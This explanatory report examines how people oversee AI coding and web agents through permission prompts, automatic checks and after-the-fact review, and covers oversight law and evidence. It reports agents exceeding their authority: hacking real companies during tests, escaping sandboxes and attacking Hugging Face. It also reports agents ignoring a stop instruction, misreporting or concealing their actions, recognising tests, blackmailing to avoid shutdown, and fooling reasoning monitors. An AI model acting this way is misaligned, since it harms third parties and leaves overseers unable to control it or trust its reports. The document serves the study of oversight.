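Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in an online shop. The agent reads files, edits code and runs commands, which are typed instructions that can do anything from starting a test to deleting a folder. Most products combine several ways of dividing the decisions:

| Arrangement | What happens | What the user decides |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | The agent shows her an action and waits | Whether this action may go ahead |
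| Standing allow-rule | The agent runs any command of a certain kind without asking | Which kinds of command need no prompt |
| Plan approval | The agent describes its approach before changing anything | Whether the approach is right |
| Interruption | She stops the agent while it works | When to step in |
| Agent's own question | The agent asks, for example, which of two fixes she prefers | The point the agent is unsure about |
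| Automatic check | A second model screens actions and blocks those it judges dangerous | The limits, in advance |

A standing rule can allow far more than its author intended. For example, a rule that lets the agent run any Python program permits almost everything, because such a program can delete files or send them elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of the command-line users of its coding agent had written an allow-rule for commands by June 2026, and many of these rules were that broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether.

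An instruction typed to the agent gives weaker protection than a rule that other software enforces. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking her, and continued after she told it to stop.

### Do experienced users watch more or care less?

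Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code asked them to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and typically lasts about 45 seconds.

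Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users who approve every step have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In a survey of 203 developers reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 57% likewise said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary.

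The same figures could also mean that users are taking less care. Prompts give a user several chances per turn to refuse something, so interrupting four more turns in every hundred may not make up for losing those chances. Anthropic used its language model to sort the interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent in only about three turns in a hundred. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

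People who do watch closely may not be watching for danger. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interruption also works poorly against such commands, since a deletion can finish before anyone can stop it.

The agent's own questions add some protection. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. But questions help only if the agent notices the problem, and an agent that mistakes a shared database for a test copy has no reason to ask.

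### An experiment with planted commands

Usage records can't show how many dangerous actions people miss, because nobody knows how many there were. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that avoided this problem. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

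The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline resembles the one in the older experiments on watching for rare events. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also reports how often the check and the testers disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

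| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Here too, the errors overlapped, and the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the test concerned dangerous commands. A developer protecting her own company's data might be more careful, although she might also see more prompts in a day than the testers did. The 89% figure doesn't measure how often the check blocks harmless commands, and a check that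 blocked everything would have scored 100%.

In ordinary use, people rejected 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39% of its plans. The low rejection rate for prompts doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97 commands in 100 if 97 were safe. Users may also reject a safe plan because they want something different. Still, people may think harder about plans, which describe in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. But the earlier experiments on joint planning found that people also accept bad plans that look plausible.

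### What a permission prompt leaves out

The typical permission prompt shows a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Products reserve more informative displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after a change, for other kinds of approval. Even reading the full command may not reveal its effects. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

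That paper analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some cases involved both. The reports leave out occasions when a prompt prevented damage, so we can't use them to estimate how often prompts work.

Carefully reviewing the finished code doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can read a password or delete a file without leaving a trace in the code. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Developers who inspected the changes to each file were more careful with some kinds of action, including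 destructive commands.

The same survey found that people who delegated more gave prompts less attention. It also found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how much and how long people had used agents. It doesn't mean that knowledge makes people careless, as it could also arise if those who approve freely see more go wrong. The survey relied on self-reports, and its participants were not a representative sample of developers.

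Software that learns from approvals can treat this inattention as trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that people may keep clicking "allow" out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. Hedwig, the coding agent that asks less often as its user approves more, could therefore remove prompts just when the user has stopped reading them.

### An independent test with ordinary users

Yan tested 113 people who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email and travel. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks. Some participants had to allow or deny every action, some decided only on actions that a language model had flagged, and some set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.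 Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| Who decided | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Participant, for every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| Model first, then participant for flagged actions | 10.0 | 54% |
| Participant's own rules | 10.9 | 40% |

The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, so every failure in the second group happened because a participant approved the action. Participants approved 46% of the unrequested actions the model sent them. In the third group, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead did so under an "allow" rule.

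Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. In each group, between 84% and 100% of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many people would welcome it. An unrequested action becomes authorized once an informed user agrees to it. Yan's figures therefore measure how firmly people hold an agent to its task, whereas the commands Anthropic planted were clearly dangerous.

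Yan's participants also stopped a far larger share of the actions they were supposed to stop than Anthropic's testers did. They saw each action described in plain language, had no other work to do, and more than one in three of the actions they saw was unrequested. The testers faced one dangerous command among many routine prompts. Together, the results suggest that people can make use of an approval prompt if it is clear and there is a fair chance that the answer should be no, but most coding prompts meet neither condition.

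### How an automatic check works

Auto mode became the starting mode for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version, which works as follows:

1. The agent may read and search files, and edit files in the project folder, without a check. The user can review and reverse those edits later.
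2. Most other actions go to a separate model. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something.
3. The model makes a quick first judgment and is told to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, it reasons through the case more carefully before deciding.
4. If the action is still blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software turns to the user.

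The second look matters because the first is cautious. Across 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first look alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%. But the full process missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed changes, and the agent overwrites the shared history of the code. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorize it. The check therefore failed most often at judging whether the user had authorized the action, which she could have answered at once if the agent had asked her clearly.

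### How strong is the other evidence for the check?

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the harm. People had chosen their own modes, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain some of the gap.

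Outside companies also tested the check. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples and helped Anthropic strengthen it. The check's miss rate on the attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. None of the company's 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against the same models without the check, so the check could have made little difference in this test.

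The programmer Simon Willison, who had predicted a major security disaster involving coding agents in 2026 (Willison, 2026), welcomed these results but wanted more independent confirmation. Yan cites one outside test, AmPermBench, in which automatic permission systems failed to stop some actions that went beyond deliberately ambiguous requests. This result agrees with Anthropic's account of where its check goes wrong.

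### Who is in charge when a second model decides?

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. If its user reviews them all and catches dangerous ones as often as Anthropic's testers did, she stops one or two. An automated check like auto mode would block about nine of the dangerous actions and about four harmless ones. If the check instead sends those 13 actions to her for approval, and she approves dangerous ones as often as Yan's participants approved unrequested ones, she stops about five. These rates come from different experiments, so the example is rough, but it shows why adding a human decision after the check can reduce protection.

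*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a related result using a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires, not a study of real reviewers. In the model, sending the reviewer more actions beyond a certain point makes the whole system less safe, because each extra prompt weakens her attention to the rest. In the same project, people who labelled 125 agent actions agreed only moderately about which were risky, so there isn't always a single right answer for a reviewer to find.

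With an automatic check, the user no longer decides on each action, but she still chooses which tasks to delegate, which outside services the agent may trust, and what it must never do. She also has to word her requests more carefully, because the check treats her words as the evidence of what she has authorized. She needs backups and records so that she can find and reverse whatever the check lets through. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects.

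Some authority also passes to the company that supplies the check. Auto mode comes with more than 20 default rules for what to block, and a user who never opens the settings has accepted Anthropic's judgment about what is dangerous. That judgment may be better than her own when she is tired. But she is in charge only in the way a supervisor who sets limits is, and only if she knows what the limits are.

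Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but its own experiment implies that an ordinary approval prompt is a poor way to do this. Reviewers would need a clear statement of what each action would affect, and few enough decisions to give each one proper attention.

### Checking the work afterwards

If people stop approving actions one by one, they have to rely more on checking the result. In February 2026, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined this in three studies using Magentic-UI, Microsoft's web agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

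In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once with the existing display, which lists the agent's steps alongside screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it instead, and only three participants noticed.

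The second study compared three summaries of finished work. People identified 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the tasks differed between displays. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the detailed record, which helped people find errors faster but barely changed their accuracy. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 with the old one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the two extra correct judgments came from no longer rejecting good answers. When they missed an error, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old. The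 study is too small to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy. The researchers also wrote the new display's annotations by hand, so automatically generated ones might work less well.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar gap between activity and understanding among 36 people overseeing coding agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the output but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied substantially.

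### What European law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, but an ordinary coding agent would not usually be covered. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop the system. A separate article requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

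These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them. According to The National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A prompt with "allow" and "deny" buttons lets the overseer refuse an action but does little to help her understand it. The Article doesn't require anyone to approve every action, so it is compatible with Anthropic's advice to lawmakers that they ask whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in not being required to interrupt its users, but its opposition to mandatory approval of each action fits the evidence on how people respond to prompts.

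In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight they require. He argued that the policies therefore give false assurance, because having a reviewer makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets its makers and buyers shift the blame to the reviewer. Green proposed that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works.

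Article 14 partly addresses this criticism by requiring oversight to be effective and by naming automation bias as a risk. But it sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch, and knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily remove it. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer caught errors as often as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, and their mistakes were unrelated, the pair would still miss about three-quarters of the errors.

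## Which assumptions fail for capable learned systems?

The EU's rules on oversight suppose that a person can understand a system, interpret its output and stop it in time. Older designs for sharing control depended on this too, and on the machine behaving in ways that made it possible. Their designers relied on seven assumptions, often with good reason:

| Assumption | An older design that relied on it |
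|---|---|
| The machine's abilities are known and stable | The Carnegie Mellon assembly team used past success rates to decide whether a robot or the operator should try next |
| Its behaviour follows from a specification that people can inspect | Engineers read Remote Agent's planning model to find the moments worth testing |
| People can judge its output | LookOut filled in a draft appointment for the user to correct |
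| People have time to step in | In supervisory control, an operator watches the machine and intervenes when necessary |
| It stays within its authority | Friday couldn't move a meeting into a forbidden lunch hour, because its planner ruled that out first |
| It reports truthfully | At level 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer acts and then informs the person |
| It behaves in use as it did in tests | The Air Force flight-tested Auto-GCAS before relying on it to save pilots |

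None of the seven holds without qualification for the AI agents of 2026, though some fail much worse than others.

### Abilities that are hard to measure

The assembly robots repeated a few tasks, so a robot that had docked a beam in 80% of its attempts would probably succeed about as often in later attempts. A general-purpose agent constantly meets new tasks, and success at a hard one doesn't guarantee success at one that people find easy. In a 2026 security test, an unreleased Anthropic model broke into real accounts on the internet. It had first spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real. According to Anthropic, it had concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet, which few people with the skill to carry out the attack would have believed.

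One ability can also get worse as another improves. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Yin and others, who found that work to improve models' reasoning made the models more likely to invent tools that don't exist or misuse real ones.

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time. A ten-hour result therefore doesn't mean that people can safely leave the model alone for ten hours. The length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is several times shorter. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which a lot of real work lacks. By May 2026 the tasks were too easy to measure the strongest models well, and METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

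The Carnegie Mellon method can still work for an agent that repeats one narrow job, such as sorting invoices, but the record starts again when the developer replaces the model.

### Behaviour that nobody specified

When Remote Agent deadlocked in flight, its engineers traced the fault to an unprotected piece of code within a day. A learned model has no comparable code for engineers to read. Its developers shape it partly through training environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring, and it may learn something other than what they intended.

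Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from February 2026, when the company undid three days of training because a model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. The model had apparently picked up the habit in environments that did mention a reviewer. In April the company froze its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults such as rewarding cheating or containing broken tasks.

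To see how much such faults matter, Anthropic's researchers trained a model on 80 environments in which it could cheat. In later simulations, the model was willing to attack outside companies, tamper with its own scoring and give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader, though nobody had specified any of this behavior. The company's released models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations, which suggests that cleaning up the environments helps.

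But developers can't always trace a fault back to its source. Anthropic looked for the origin of the faulty reasoning in its 2026 incidents and found no single cause, though adding training environments designed to teach better conduct made the fault less common. Developers can therefore change how often a model misbehaves without knowing what rule it is following. They can still inspect the ordinary software around the model, such as the rules that control which files and networks it can reach.

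### Output that is hard to judge

A LookOut user could check a draft appointment at a glance because she had just read the message it came from. An agent may produce a long report or thousands of lines of code, with no single correct answer to compare it with. Mitchell and colleagues add that when several models work together, one planning, another acting and a third evaluating, important information can disappear before a person sees any output. People may be unable to answer even a simple question, such as why the agent chose a certain tool.

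Specialists have trouble too. Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged some training environments as faulty, but human reviewers who worked on these systems professionally dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

People can still judge an agent's output if they can check it without relying on the agent. JPL's engineers, for example, ran Claude's driving commands on a simulated rover before sending them to Mars. This works only where someone has built a good enough test, which is much harder to do for a business strategy than for a rover drive.

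### Too little time, or nobody watching

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train offline got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take 900 actions in two and a half hours.

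Supervisory control also assumes that an operator is at the console, but laboratories run far too many tests for someone to watch each one. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an attentive supervisor would have had plenty of time to intervene. But the company generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, after the tests had finished, and it didn't discover an incident from January until August at the earliest.

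Software can fill part of this gap. Anthropic now uses a program that watches for an agent's attempts to leave a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The operator in supervisory control had to notice a problem before anything stopped, but here she decides what to do after the program has stopped the agent.

### Agents that went beyond their authority

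Unlike Friday, an agent built on a language model receives many of its limits as text, which it may misread or disregard. In 2026 several laboratories disclosed that their agents had reached outside systems without permission. In some cases the testers had set up the test incorrectly, and in others the agents exceeded a limit that was in place.

| Case | What people had set up | What the agents did |
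|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security tests (four incidents) | The models were supposed to be offline, but the connection was open; testers set no limits on targets | Got into real organizations' systems |
| Meta's security test | A misconfiguration that allowed internet access | Broke into another company |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | Internet access was deliberate; the prompt listed permitted and forbidden systems | Took unauthorized actions on the live internet |
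| OpenAI's tests in July | A closed environment | Broke out and attacked the AI company Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's form-filling test | A request to complete a practice government form | Submitted the real form when the practice one was unavailable |

In Anthropic's security tests, each model had to find a hidden piece of text on a practice computer. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside company had left the connection open. A case involving Meta's Muse model had a similar cause. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini also hacked three companies during a security test in May, and quotes critics who blame many of the incidents on poor security at the companies. Anthropic believes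 its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended.

The misconfiguration gave the models an opportunity but only partly explains their behavior. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, because it assumed that a company it could reach, with the same name as the fictional target, must be part of the exercise. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it concluded that they also involved recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic now advises testers to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of statements of fact ("You do not have internet access"), because a model may reasonably doubt a statement that turns out to be false.

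An accidental connection cannot explain what happened in the test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. OpenAI says that the agents had permission to attack only a simulated network, and that the prompt named several systems as off limits. Two of the 19 known events involved OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another laboratory's models. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to deceive a real software developer. Anthropic reviewed the case and found that the model was very hard to turn back once the attack had begun, even after being told that it was dealing with real people.

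In July, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents were involved in the attack on Hugging Face. They shared advice on a message board they had created. According to OpenAI's report, as described in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), 93% of the tasks they discussed came from the hardest 22%. Fortune interprets the attack as an extended case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a route its developers didn't intend. That fits a group of agents trying to pass a test better than one with plans of its own. METR (2026) sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to examine the agents' behaviour. They took no payment, but their review mostly covered a single week in July and left out earlier incidents in training.

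Cybersecurity tests encourage a model to look for ways around obstacles, so they probably overstate how often agents would do this in an office. But agents have also overstepped in ordinary work. Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* describes a Claude agent that, without being asked to, got past a paywall to collect public voting totals for a statistics project.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

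Capable models don't always stay within clearly stated limits. The UK institute ran simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off. The model completed an unauthorized attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which was tested fewer times. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that some attacks came after an explicit statement that anything not listed was out of bounds. In some runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that an action was outside its limits, then justified it as harmless or not expressly forbidden.

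Late in September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It was less likely to leave a difficult job unfinished, but it sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying in scope. An agent has to keep working after an error message to be of much use, but if it tries to get around every obstacle, it may also try to get around a prohibition.

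Designers can still enforce the limits of an agent's authority with software outside the model, as the keep-in zones do for Perseverance. The rover's AutoNav never searches its own software for a way out of its zone, but OpenAI's agents found a previously unknown flaw. A barrier around a capable agent therefore has to withstand the effort engineers would expect from a human attacker.

### Reports that can mislead

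A person who learns about a system's action only afterwards depends on the system's report of it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done. In other internal tests, OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to conceal their behaviour (*OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI*, Insurance Journal, 2026).

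An agent can also mislead without hiding anything. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents. Claude Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic used this to explain the attack. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

Researchers reran the model from various points in the record with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed fresh copies of the model single results from the incident without the preceding history, and these copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. The model was therefore able to recognize real systems from the evidence,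 but something about the course of the task seems to have biased how it interpreted that evidence.

This weakens a defence that developers use. Anthropic tested new monitors that read an agent's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, after reading the model's reasoning, they concluded, like the model, that the systems were simulated. Biased reasoning would cause a similar problem in the off-switch game, where the robot defers only because it treats a person's objection as evidence.

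A log kept by separate software is more trustworthy than an agent's own summary because it records what the agent did, regardless of what the agent believed. But outsiders also depend on what the developer chooses to publish. In September, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German website for programmers. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such cases, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

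### Tests that a model can recognize

Auto-GCAS does the same calculation on a test flight as on a mission, but a language model can take account of signs that it is being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models may well do better.

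A model that recognizes a test may behave well because it expects someone to examine the result, or badly because it believes its actions will have no effect. Anthropic saw the second when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 situation as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. If the systems had been real, they might have stopped, or they might have convinced themselves that those systems were simulated too.

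A test can also leave out the situation that matters. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misconduct this serious. The company had never run a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the exercise's limits.

Testing is still useful, and it is why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But developers learn more from a bad result than from a good one. If a model exceeds its authority in a test, they know it can do so, whereas good behavior could also mean that the model recognized the test or that the test didn't include the right circumstances.

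### Can an agent earn autonomy?

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a document on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, comes with guidance on managing agents, which acknowledges that people can't approve every action in a long chain. It advises developers to relax approvals based on an agent's performance rather than grant autonomy by default. It also advises organizations to match their checks to how risky, reversible and complex each action is.

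There is a good case for dropping routine permission prompts. In Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment, people approved most of the dangerous commands, so keeping every prompt may protect very little. Dropping the routine ones would leave people more attention for the rest. Employers treat new staff in a similar way. Zheng and colleagues point out that if permission is separate from ability, an organization can also reduce an agent's permission without reassessing what it can do.

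An agent's track record is good evidence about frequent mistakes. If it completes 1,000 similar actions without an error, its error rate on such actions is probably below 0.3%. That may be good enough for renaming files, but over a million actions it would allow up to 3,000 errors, far too many if each one deleted a customer's data.

Records provide much less evidence about failures that depend on rare circumstances. As in the example of the booking that sends out a confidential attachment, a trial of 1,000 tasks can easily contain no accident. If one task in 10,000 puts an agent in a situation where it does serious harm 80% of the time, users who stop checking and give it a million tasks should expect it to do serious harm about 80 times.

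Anthropic's records show a gap of this kind. After its first disclosures, the company searched about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other work and found no case as severe as the four incidents, which consisted of seven runs. Yet in the rebuilt situation, Mythos 5 did serious harm about four times out of five. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the transcripts came from many models and mostly from very different tasks. But the overall record alone would have given little reason to expect such a high rate in the rebuilt situation.

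Earlier simulations suggested that unusual pressure could lead models to behave in ways they don't in everyday use. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a study of models from several developers, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor to avoid being shut down. An assistant that books meetings for a year will probably never face a comparable situation, so its good record can't show how it would respond to one.

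Strategic failure, in which an agent behaves well only while people are checking, is even harder to detect. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an agent is of this kind. After 10,000 approved actions, the chance is still 1%, because a dependable agent would have built up the same perfect record. Relaxing the approvals would then let the strategic agent behave differently. None of the 2026 incidents proves that an agent has followed such a strategy, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its own cases, but a clean record could not rule one out.

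The comparison with employees also has limits. A flaw in a model is present in every copy, whereas a dishonest employee can usually be in only one place. Thousands of copies can build up a track record quickly, but that record may cover only the same ordinary tasks.

Earned autonomy therefore makes most sense for actions whose failures are common enough to show up in a record and easy to reverse. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent that saves changes to a version-controlled project, where people can undo them, with an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant. A long run of successes could justify dropping approvals for the coding agent, but the chemical plant agent's worst error may happen only once. The Singapore guidance also calls for stricter checks on risky and irreversible actions. It explicitly does not address agents that work exactly as engineered but pursue the wrong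 goals, so nobody should treat it as protection against strategic failure.

### Was older automation really more predictable?

Older machines also surprised people, despite having written specifications. Remote Agent deadlocked in flight after thousands of runs on the ground, Friday cancelled a meeting with a director, and the pilots of the 737 MAX had not been told that MCAS existed. People also had trouble judging automated output and finding time to intervene long before language models existed. Learned systems have mostly made these old problems worse.

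Before the incidents of 2026, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. The incidents were not catastrophes, so they don't refute that estimate, but Anthropic says they have changed its view of how severe the consequences of known faults can be.

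Learned systems also have abilities that would have helped the crews and operators of older machines. They can ask what a person meant, explain a proposal in ordinary language and respond to an objection that no programmer anticipated. When researchers edited the record of Claude Opus 4.7's incident to include clues that an attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead with the attack much less often. Developers can also retrain a model after an incident, and the fall from 80% to 30% in the rebuilt test may reflect such retraining.

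It is unclear how far a supervisor can rely on a model to recognize its mistake and stop. The unreleased Anthropic model that mistook the internet for a replica stopped its attack when it recognized that its target was real. This looks like clear progress over MCAS, since a captain fighting MCAS had no way to make it recognize its mistake. But when the researchers reran the model from points in the same record, it continued the attack in most runs.
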